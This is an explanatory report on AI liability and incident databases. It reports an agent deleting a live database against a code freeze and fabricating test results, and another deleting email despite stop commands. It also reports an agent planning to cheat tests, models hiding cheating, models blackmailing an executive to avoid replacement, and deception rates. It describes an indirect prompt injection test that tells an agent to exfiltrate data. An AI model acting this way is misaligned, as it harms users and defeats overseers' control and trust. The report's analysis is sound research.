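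OpenAI has described a second weakness that matters more for these cases. On the day the Raines sued, the company said in a post called "Helping people when they need it most" that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, as parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

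This differs from the drift that affects sepsis alarms, because the model and the population of users can stay the same while one conversation grows. An examiner might get good answers to a thousand separate questions about self-harm and still learn little about how the chatbot would respond to the thousandth message of a single conversation. The people who talk to a chatbot for months are also likely to include some of those who most need the safeguard.

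### The cases in San Francisco

In February 2026 a California judge coordinated *Raine* with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) shows that OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused most of the proceedings until a judge was assigned to the cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases in the original request involved deaths and two involved minors.

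The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that 33 coordinated lawsuits were before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December 2026. In the case named in the title, the father of a 15-year-old alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and steered his son towards despair. He says the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. It would be hard to base a libel claim on this, because libel requires a false statement of fact. Separately, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

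A central question in San Francisco is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, which requires them to prove that the design was defective and caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI says it is a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have typically treated software as a service, including medical software that advises doctors. Judge Conway's ruling helps the families, but it came from a federal court in Florida and does not bind a California court.

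Even if the families win that argument, they will have to prove causation, and Volokh's hypothetical gives little guidance on that. An employer who withdraws a job offer after reading a false accusation can identify the sentence that caused the decision, but months of messages may contain no such sentence. OpenAI can argue that illness, or anything else in the person's life during those months, was the cause, and the families will still have to show that the conversations made a difference.

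## The AI that commits a crime, and recorded harm by agents and by people using AI

The chatbots in the San Francisco lawsuits could only send messages, but AI agents can also use tools that developers connect to the model, such as a web browser, a payment account or a company's database. A person who spent a stranger's money or wiped a company's files could be committing a crime, and some legal scholars ask what the law should do when a program does the same. One of their best-known examples comes from an art gallery.

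### A program that bought ecstasy

In autumn 2014 the Swiss artists Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, gave a program called the Random Darknet Shopper $100 in bitcoin a week. Each week it bought one random item from Agora, a marketplace on a hidden part of the internet, and had it sent to Switzerland (Next Nature, 2015). It bought counterfeit jeans, a baseball cap with a hidden camera and a scan of a passport, and a gallery in St. Gallen displayed them. It also bought ten ecstasy pills, which arrived vacuum-packed in a DVD case.

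The public prosecutor's office seized the work on 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed. Sophos (2015) reported that the artists considered themselves responsible for everything the program did. According to Vice, they expected drug charges for three months, but the prosecutor dropped the case on the grounds that possessing the ecstasy pills was a reasonable way to start a public debate about the questions the exhibition raised. Dazed reported that the authorities destroyed the pills and returned everything else, including the program.

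In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professors Abbott and Sarch open with an artist who bought ecstasy and a Hungarian passport and whom Swiss police took "into custody", then reveal that the artist was an AI. Their version is playful and much closer to the facts than Hallevy's story of the factory robot, but it exaggerates in the same direction. The passport was only a scan, and the authorities only seized some property. The program picked a listing at random, which hardly meets Abbott and Sarch's definition of AI as a machine that can do tasks that typically require human cognition.

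The artists could not have been very surprised either. If one listing in ten was for drugs, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that 12 random purchases would include at least one drug is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Abbott and Sarch accept that the real case may be "relatively straightforward", so they change it.

### When no person is to blame

Each of Abbott and Sarch's changes removes someone a court could hold responsible. Volunteers around the world might have written the program, or it might have no owner. In the most detailed version, a "Harvard Automated Shopper" buys class materials for new students. It learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material on the dark web and has it delivered to student housing, where students die. In this hypothetical, the programmers took reasonable care and could not have foreseen this.

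They call it a "Hard AI Crime" when a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no identifiable person has acted with criminal fault. They think nearly all other AI crimes are "reducible" to somebody's wrongdoing, just as a battery committed with a rock is the crime of the person who threw it. This can be true even if the result was unforeseeable. For example, if hackers use an AI to steal money and it unexpectedly shuts down a power grid, legislators could make the hackers criminally liable for the shutdown too. Similarly, a burglar in some places can be guilty of murder if the startled homeowner has a fatal heart attack. This reasoning doesn't cover the Harvard programmers, because they committed no initial crime.

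Abbott and Sarch take seriously the case for punishing the AI itself. Courts already convict corporations, which have no minds of their own. A conviction might deter the people who build and own AI systems, and it would publicly condemn the harm. To establish a guilty mind, a court might attribute a human's mental state to the AI, or examine whether the program could take account of the interests the law protects and gave them too little weight.

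Abbott and Sarch nevertheless conclude that punishing AI is not justified. Legislators would have to make AI systems legal persons and rewrite basic requirements of criminal law, and AI systems might gradually acquire rights, as corporations have. They prefer to designate a "Responsible Person" for each AI. For a commercial product, this would by default be the manufacturer or supplier. Otherwise it would be the owner, the developer or the user, in that order. That person would face penalties for failing to supervise the AI properly. A fund financed by a tax on AI could compensate victims whom this arrangement does not cover.

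The Harvard case shows exactly where the law has a gap, but the gap depends largely on the stipulation that nobody was careless. The programmers let a shopping program buy from any website, with no list of approved sellers. A prosecutor might argue that some dangerous purchase was foreseeable, even if this one was not. Abbott and Sarch reject a general crime of building software that could foreseeably cause some serious harm, because it would have covered most early developers of the internet. They noted in 2019 that no high-profile Hard AI Crime had yet occurred.

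### Agents that refuse illegal orders

More recently, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventing such crimes by imposing legal duties directly on AI agents and requiring developers to build agents that refuse to break important laws, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which would obey the law only when breaking it might have bad consequences for their user. Earlier scholars doubted that programmers could translate statutes into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues reply that language models can already read and reason about laws as written, though imperfectly.

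The proposal would give agents duties without rights. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) calls this the proposal's central innovation and looks for precedents in existing legal systems, including Spain's.

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the danger with two invented cases. In one, set in 2028, criminals instruct an AI agent to find and extort members of an online chat group who have recently made money from cryptocurrency. The agent identifies a 16-year-old boy from an old email address, makes fake sexual images of him and threatens to send them to hundreds of people he knows. He pays $90,000. In the other, an American president orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival, and they hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

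The second case explains why the proposal focuses on governments. American officials are often immune from lawsuits, and some readings of a 2024 Supreme Court decision would protect the president from prosecution even for this. A soldier would have a duty to refuse the order and might fear prison. An agent has no such fear, so it would refuse only if it were designed to. O'Keefe and colleagues say they chose the cases to show opportunities for lawbreaking, not to predict how much of it there will be.

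In both cases a human gives the unlawful order, so neither shows an agent breaking the law to carry out a lawful one. The proposal covers that situation too: according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, a law-following agent would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out a lawful order. The same report raises the problem of the literal enforcer. Agents probably should not follow every law perfectly, and designers would have to decide whether an agent should interpret a statute by its text or its purpose. Hart and Fuller debated a similar question. A shopping bot that strictly followed the law would have refused to buy the ecstasy, so the Swiss prosecutor could not have decided that the art justified the purchase.

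### Ninety-two failures without an attacker

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published comparison of agent failures. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, and found 602 candidate events. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records from 2022 to September 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. They recorded separately how each event became public and whether anyone suffered a real consequence.

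| Type of record | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that someone disclosed to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

The failures with no attacker include destructive commands, unrequested posts and robots that moved wrongly. Some do not involve the kind of agent that O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind, because the registry also covers self-driving vehicles and other machines without a language model. In 38 of the 92, a generative system took the harmful action itself, and 34 of those 38 caused real harm.

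Kumar and colleagues compared these records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 constructed test cases for AI agents. Each case combines one of 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use with one of 62 attacks. For example, a user might ask an agent to fetch a product review that contains a hidden instruction to send private data to an attacker. A safe agent reports the review and ignores the instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection.

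All 1,054 InjecAgent cases have an attacker, so an agent could pass every one and still delete a database that nobody had attacked. InjecAgent is designed to measure resistance to one kind of attack, and attacks do happen. In May 2026, according to an entry in Atherton's roundup, someone used a Morse code message to get a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. But a good InjecAgent score is not general evidence of safety, just as the trolley problem is not a forecast of crashes. Kumar and colleagues write that to test for the other failures, evaluators would have to vary an agent's workload, permissions and means of recovery without adding an attacker.

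The failure rate of agents cannot be calculated from the registry, because nobody knows how many tasks they carried out. The 92 failures would be about one in 11,000 if agents had carried out a million tasks, and about one in 11 million if they had carried out a billion. The number of failures is also uncertain, because companies rarely publish cases in which a safeguard worked, many failures never become public, and one record can cover a single victim or a large campaign.

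The share of records that involve real harm mostly reflects who publishes them. It is 24% among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, but 31% if the largest source, an independent security research site, is excluded. In the same group, 54% of records about fully autonomous systems involve real harm, compared with 8% of those about simple assistants. This gap does not prove that autonomy is dangerous, because most of the assistant records describe weaknesses that researchers found before anyone was hurt. When Kumar and colleagues used the full catalogue and gave each level of autonomy the same mix of record types, the shares were 45% for fully autonomous systems and 42% for simple assistants. They warn that some of the groups behind this adjustment contain only one or two records.

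Other reasons for caution are that the second person who checked the labels could see the first person's answers, and that the researchers' employer sells security products for agents. The registry is still good evidence that failures without an attacker exist and cause harm.

### A deleted database

One of the registry's cases has become a standard example. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out a Replit agent that writes and runs code from plain-English instructions. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system should change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, wiping records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported.

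When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced what looked like a confession, writing that it had run commands without permission and "destroyed months of work in seconds." It also wrote that he could not restore the data, but he did. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, named after Lemkin's company, the agent had also fabricated test results and data.

If a human contractor had done all this, a prosecutor might suspect deliberate damage followed by a cover-up. The technical explanation starts with the agent's permissions, because Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction and evidently did not lock the database. The agent was working on software in development but could also change the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that this "should never be possible". Tom's Hardware reported that the company began to separate the development and live databases automatically,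 which Masad said was "to prevent this categorically". Replit also announced better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

None of those safeguards depends on why the agent ran the command. An agent without access to the live database cannot delete it, whether the agent has misread an instruction, lost track of it or disregarded it. A duty to obey the law might have helped less, because the agent had already broken a direct instruction and there is little reason to expect it would have followed a statute more reliably. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that getting an AI to do what the user intends is a separate, unsolved technical problem, and they offer law-following as a complement.

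The apparent confession is weak evidence of intent. The agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", as a person might, but a language model can produce that explanation whether or not anything like panic occurred, just as ChatGPT could write a plausible court opinion for a case that did not exist. The same agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data, so there is no reason to trust its account of its motives.

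The fake data and false test results are harder to dismiss. They might be ordinary fabrication, or the agent might have produced them because they made its work look successful. To find out which, an investigator would need the agent's activity logs and any reasoning it wrote out before acting. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want developers to keep such records and give them to investigators on request. They point out that public incident databases usually lack these records.

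Abbott and Sarch would probably call this case reducible, because an identifiable supplier could have separated the databases beforehand. It may not be a crime at all. Lemkin, at least, treated it as a lesson about the product and told Fortune that next time he would challenge what the agent told him.

### An inbox and a stop command

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on getting AI systems to do what people intend, connected her email to OpenClaw, a freely available agent that can run on a user's own computer. She wrote on X that she had told it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent began deleting messages without asking. She sent commands from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and stopped it there.

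Yue blamed the size of the real inbox. A language model can only work with a limited amount of text at once, so when a task grows too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. She thought the summary had left out her instruction to wait. If so, the agent did not override the instruction at that point, because it was no longer in the text the agent was working from.

That does not explain why the later commands to stop failed. The software may not have passed them to the model in time, or the model may have received them and continued. Only the second would be disobedience in any useful sense, but a headline about an agent that ignored its user could describe either.

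| | Replit | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| What the user had said | Change nothing | Suggest deletions and wait |
| What the agent could do anyway | Delete the live database | Delete email |
| A safeguard that would have prevented it | Separate databases | No power to delete without approval |
| What would bear on intent | Whether its reasoning mentioned the freeze before the deletion | Whether the model received the stop commands before it continued |

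Ezell and colleagues list "excessive tool access" among the conditions that can lead to an incident, alongside defects in the system and errors in how the agent interprets or carries out a task. The two cases show why it helps to look at access first. An investigator can establish an agent's permissions from its settings, often within minutes, while the reasons for its actions may stay unclear even with full logs. OpenClaw also lacked a stop control that Yue could use remotely. Kenji Urada's co-workers were similarly unable to stop the robot.

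### When a model misreports what it did

Missing safeguards do not explain every failure. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published an estimate of how often its models deceived users, based on conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic. It counted an answer as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or what the model had done. The rate was 4.8% for an earlier model, o3, and 2.1% for GPT-5 when it reasoned before answering. Unlike the registry's counts, these are rates, because OpenAI knew how many answers it had examined. However, OpenAI was measuring its own products, and its definition of deception does not require intent to mislead.

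Other evidence comes closer to showing an aim. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. They also cite research which found that when developers penalise a model for reasoning about cheating, the model may learn to hide the behaviour. A court looking for evidence of a guilty mind in such reasoning might therefore find the least in systems whose developers had tried hardest to remove reasoning about cheating.

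The simulation in Colonel Hamilton's drone story never took place, but in June 2025 Anthropic did place 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces. Some blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to have them replaced, although nobody had told them to. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

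These results strengthen the case for taking Hallevy's question seriously. An agent that writes out a plan to cheat and then carries it out comes much closer than the Akashi robot did to having an aim, which is Hallevy's test for intention. Critics can still deny that writing a plan is the same as intending something, but they can no longer argue that such behaviour occurs only in invented cases. The results also support O'Keefe and colleagues' view that developers should build in restraint, though they give some reason to doubt that an agent that behaves lawfully in a test will do so afterwards.

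### A video call in Hong Kong

In many other recorded cases, a person used AI to commit a crime, so nobody needs to ask what the machine intended. One example is the $25.6 million scam mentioned earlier, which targeted Arup, a British engineering company.

In January 2024 an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a request, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, for help with a confidential transaction. He suspected a scam, but his doubts went away when he joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. He made 15 transfers, totaling 200 million Hong Kong dollars, to five local bank accounts. He discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office.

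Everyone else on the call was fake. Hong Kong police said that the criminals had used AI and public footage of the real people to make videos imitating their faces and voices. Because the criminals had recorded the videos in advance, the figures on screen could not hold a conversation. They asked the employee to introduce himself, gave him instructions and ended the call. Arup later said that nobody had broken into its computer systems.

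The AI worked as designed, producing convincing pictures and speech as it might for a film studio. The criminals intended to steal the money, and they supplied the plan, the false story and the bank accounts. Under Abbott and Sarch's test, the crime is reducible to human conduct, as in the thrown-rock case, and ordinary fraud law covers it. The employee could probably have exposed the fraud by calling the chief financial officer on a number they already had.

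The practical difficulty is finding the criminals. Abbott and Sarch largely set aside cases in which a guilty person exists but the police cannot identify them, as less interesting for the design of the law. But they cite an estimate that the chance of prosecution for a cyberattack in the United States is 0.05%, compared with 46% for a violent crime. For victims of AI-assisted fraud, this low chance of prosecution may matter far more than the gap the Harvard shopper reveals.

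Designing AI agents to follow the law would help prevent some misuse. In O'Keefe and colleagues' extortion case, an agent could refuse to make sexual images of a 16-year-old because the request is illegal whatever the purpose. A request to imitate an executive's face gives no similar sign of a crime unless the software also receives the script or the bank details. Criminals can also choose tools without these restrictions, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect a healthy demand for AI henchmen if developers are free to sell them.

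The Agent Incident Registry excludes deepfakes, so it omits frauds like the one against Arup. The AI Incident Database includes them, and Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 lists 27 entries under scams and impersonation and 11 under agents and cybersecurity. In one $13,000 extortion scam, a voice reportedly imitated a Washington man's daughter. Another scam, involving nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, targeted a senior in Ontario and reportedly used a fake video of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister.

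It is also becoming harder to separate misuse by people from harm by agents. One of the 11 entries is a ransomware operation, driven by a language model, that reportedly targeted a live database in July 2026. It closely resembles the henchman that O'Keefe and colleagues imagined for 2028. People who start such an operation remain the offenders, but investigators may have to work out which actions those people ordered and which the agent chose.

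## What the incident databases show in total, and what they miss

The AI Incident Database lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022. Editors added 466 incidents between August 2025 and July 2026, going by the incident numbers in Atherton's quarterly roundups. That figure is not directly comparable with the 362, because it counts incidents by when editors added them, and some had happened years earlier. Late additions also raise the totals for past years, so the count for 2025 will probably go up.

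The OECD's automated monitor lists many more incidents than the AI Incident Database. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database has for the whole of 2025. By mid-September, the OECD listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards together. Duplicates account for part of the difference. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined both databases with a third, the AIAAIC repository of AI incidents and controversies. After OECD entries that involved no actual harm were dropped and records of the same event were merged, 9,001 incidents remained from January 2016 to early September 2026. The OECD's monitor alone had listed 9,218 incidents that spring, not counting hazards, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

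These totals can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because more people use it each year and more journalists write about it. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that doesn't measure risk either, since AI news includes product launches and company results. A single well-documented entry can prove that a kind of failure happens, much as Fuller needed only one example, the truck on a pedestal, to make his point.

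### What 148 new entries were about

Atherton sorted the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 into ten groups.

| Group | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 | 18% |
| Political and civic influence | 25 | 17% |
| Errors in legal, journalistic and other formal records | 19 | 13% |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | 12% |
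| Fake sexual images and sexual abuse | 12 | 8% |
| Privacy, identity, reputation and other fake media | 12 | 8% |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or delusions | 11 | 7% |
| Agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 11 | 7% |
| Decisions by public bodies and other institutions | 8 | 5% |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | 3% |

About half of the 148 entries (76) are in four groups where a person has typically used a working AI system to deceive or abuse somebody: scams, political influence, sexual images, and privacy and reputation. The main hypothetical cases are about what a machine does or advises, and misuse comes up only in variants such as O'Keefe and colleagues' extortion story. Driverless cars, the subject of the most famous hypothetical, account for only about nine entries, or ten counting a Tesla with driver assistance.

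As with the robotaxi entries, the shares partly reflect the editors' research, and Atherton warns against reading them as frequencies. After reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press and then worked backwards to earlier cases. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 political entries are about Kosovo, and without them political influence would drop from second place to joint sixth. The search preserved events that the international press had ignored, but a similar search in another small country might turn up just as many.

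### Intended harm, and harm after release

MIT's tracker covers the whole AI Incident Database, and a language model assigns the labels. The model labeled about half of all incidents as intentional. Of the tracker's seven risk categories, "malicious actors" has the most incidents, the great majority of them fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. AI systems' own failures and limitations come second. The most common purpose of the systems involved was making deepfake videos.

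The share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share that MIT attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell. The number of such failures could still have risen. Suppose unreliable systems caused 40 of the 100 incidents in a database one year, and 70 of the 350 a few years later. Their share would have fallen from 40% to 20%, even though they caused 30 more incidents.

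Only 2% of incidents carry the label "pre-deployment". This is almost inevitable in a database built from news, since a system that nobody has used yet rarely harms anyone or attracts a reporter. The figure is weak evidence of when people made the mistakes. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users became news after its release, but the company had made the error earlier, in how it weighted its training signals.

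### The study of incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at failure modes. It collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have, 86% of them from the OECD's monitor. Two researchers read each one and chose the failure mode most directly involved.

| Failure mode | Incidents | Share | Largest type within it |
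|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation and oversight | 779 | 59% | Use that breaks the norms of its setting (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | General unreliability (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

In one incident of the largest type, in 2023, Snapchat's new chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The model may have been working normally for an adult audience, but Snap had released it to children. Invented answers, the failure behind Volokh's libel case, account for only 47 of the 1,331 incidents.

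Misuse makes up 22% here, whereas MIT's tracker classifies about half of incidents as intentional. The two studies use mostly different databases, one covers only children, and misuse is not quite the same as intention. Still, the gap is a good reason not to quote either figure as the share of AI harm that people cause on purpose.

Recording a single failure mode for each incident also hides systemic failures. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues count this as general unreliability, although they note that nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police acted. The totals therefore leave out the procedure that made an ordinary false alarm frightening.

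The researchers tested their labels on 150 incidents that both had coded separately. Their agreement was 0.73 for the kind of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual threshold is 0.80 for firm conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones, so Jiao and colleagues call their findings on failure modes provisional. They agreed less on whether an incident with unconfirmed harm had a plausible worst case, scoring 0.58 on a similar scale.

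The four totals are probably somewhat more reliable than this suggests. The coders had the most trouble distinguishing breaches of social norms from breaches of regulations, and improper use from malicious use. Both kinds of breach count as deployment failures and both kinds of use count as misuse, so those disagreements would not change the totals.

### How an event gets into a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* describes how incidents reach a public database as a funnel with six filters. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved and make a record that survives. That record has to reach someone willing to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

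Small differences at each filter multiply. If a dramatic event, such as a fatal robotaxi crash, had a 90% chance of passing each filter, it would have a 53% chance of passing all six (0.9⁶). If a slow and diffuse harm had a 50% chance at each, it would have less than a 2% chance of passing all six (0.5⁶). These percentages are invented, but they show how a database could over-represent one kind of event relative to another by a factor of 34 without anybody being careless. Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to most favour events that are sudden, novel and obviously connected with AI, with victims who speak English and can make themselves heard.

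In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database and found much the same bias. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, only a small fraction of those stories reach the database, and almost all that do are in English. A few prolific submitters, including current and former editors, have each supplied hundreds of reports. One submitter described giving up the search for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out. The number of reports about an incident is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it received, let alone how serious it was.

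News coverage can push the count up or down over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that growing public interest adds incidents to the database, while incidents that have become routine stop making the news. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger, though no one has measured this. If it is, the rise from 233 to 362 would understate the real increase.

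Aviation, the model for the AI Incident Database, has had a similar problem with its press coverage. According to *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 even as accidents became rarer. Official investigations are also incomplete, since only 57% of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a published final report. But apart from the Tempe crash, very few AI incidents have anything like such a report.

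### How little the reports explain

Richards and colleagues accept that the database has not achieved its original aim of helping engineers avoid each other's mistakes, because news stories seldom contain enough technical detail. The editors have tried to fill the gap by asking developers and users of AI systems to respond. By March 2025, 48 of the 962 incidents had at least one report tagged as a response, but most of these were comments by victims, politicians or others, or company remarks to journalists. Only five were proactive official statements from the organisation responsible, and none described what it had learned or would do differently.

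The databases give little detail, which also limits later research based on them. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, gathered 9,705 entries from three databases to study how organisations and others respond to AI failures, and used a single media article to represent each entry. They warn that a reported response may be only an announcement.

Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. They also checked whether companies warn their investors, since American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's disclosures from before and after. In half of these, the company mentioned the relevant type of risk neither before nor after the incident. The filings covered the relevant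 type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to news media or the democratic process. This is unsurprising in documents written for shareholders, and it means company filings would not make up for what journalists overlook.

Richards and colleagues suggest another use for the database, which is to study how people react to failures. Incidents in which nobody could identify either the developer or the user of the system made up 9.4% of the total, and most of them involved deepfakes. Yet they made up 29% of the incidents with a tagged response, because victims, schools and legislators had spoken up where no company could be held to account. News stories are decent evidence of these reactions, even when they are poor evidence of what went wrong in the system.

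### Twelve entries and four million conversations

Exposure is how much people use a system, and without knowing it, nobody can turn a count of incidents into a rate. Mengesha and colleagues show how much this matters by considering conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations the chatbot encourages such thoughts or behavior, or fails to discourage them.

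They first had a language model search the AI Incident Database. It found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were about individuals, three reported safety tests in which chatbots gave bad answers, and three were broader stories. The model then estimated how many cases each entry stood for, and its total for the 12 was between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of these came from two of the broader stories. One was a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms.

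The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases were left. The count for 2025 could therefore be three, 12, 77 or 110,025, depending on the database and on what one counts.

Mengesha and colleagues started their own estimate with the number of Americans who use chatbots each week, which they put at about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers assumed the same rate for other chatbots. They then applied the share of unsatisfactory answers in OpenAI's tests, which they estimated at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

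| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a bad answer | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a bad answer | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

On these estimates, each such conversation had become safer, but the total number of bad answers rose because so many more people were using chatbots. A regulator would want to know both, since someone who looked only at the first row would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous.

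The estimates are rough. OpenAI's tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so the 60% may be too high for ordinary ones, and companion apps popular with teenagers may behave quite differently from ChatGPT. The figures also don't include deaths or injuries, since a bad answer does not always lead to harm. Allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the others, the researchers put the chance that use had grown while the risk per conversation had fallen at 59%. They gave a 10% chance that the risk per conversation had risen, and a 32% chance that the data were insufficient to tell.

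The researchers could not determine a trend for deepfake scams or cyberattacks, because attackers don't announce how many people they target and failed attempts mostly go unreported. This makes it especially hard to tell whether the risk from scams, the largest group in Atherton's table, is growing. The Agent Incident Registry has the same gap.

### Two experts and ten incidents

The databases also count a fatal crash and a misread name at a graduation as one incident each. Severity ratings might correct for this if experts agreed on them. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and rated each incident for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on quadratic weighted kappa, which equals 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements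 more than small ones. Their agreement on how risky each system was under the EU's AI Act was 0.56.

Differences between reviewers' ratings can change the statistics because the tracker lets readers select incidents above a chosen severity. If one reviewer rates a scam just above that threshold and the other rates it just below, whether the scam is counted depends on whose rating is used.

The 0.31 comes from only ten incidents and may be misleadingly low. Kappa can be low when most ratings are the same, as they may be when reviewers must score every scam for physical injury. Researchers also seem to agree more on the kind of harm than on its severity. Allmendinger and colleagues compared a language model's labels with a human coder's, for categories such as type of risk and kind of victim, and reported agreement of 0.92 across 100 incidents.

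MIT ran the pilot mainly to find out whether language models could replace human reviewers. Several models matched the two experts on severity without special help, but the experts' own agreement was only 0.31, so matching them is a low standard. The EU risk levels were harder, and four of the eight models agreed with the experts' final verdicts less often than chance would predict. After the researchers clarified the instructions, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level on all five sets of labels. However, Opus 4.6 had itself proposed the clarifications after reading the models' reasoning about the same ten incidents. MIT plans to check later versions on incidents it has held back.

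### Why drift and specification errors may go unrecorded

Drift is likely to be missed at the first filter, detection. Nothing breaks on a particular day, and each wrong output looks like an ordinary mistake. Only someone who has compared results over time can see that mistakes have become more common. Even then, the AI Incident Database's editors look first for a specific event, and there may not be one.

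These failures usually enter the database through a published study, and a study may produce only one entry. Richards and colleagues mention an incident in which a hospital sepsis model, evidently Epic's, made far more errors than advertised. Epic's model had missed 1,709 cases in Michigan alone, but the database records them all under a single incident number. The problem there was poor accuracy rather than drift, but a drifting model would probably have to enter the database the same way.

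Incident reports are also incomplete in medicine, where reporting is compulsory. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 adverse event reports that American regulators received about AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. About 91% were labelled "malfunction", a category designed for hardware, which poorly fits a model that gets worse because its patients have changed. Every report omitted the event's location, and 32% omitted its date. Two reports recorded a death, but in both the family indicated that the device was not to blame. Babic and colleagues add that the devices with the most reports may simply have the most conscientious manufacturers.

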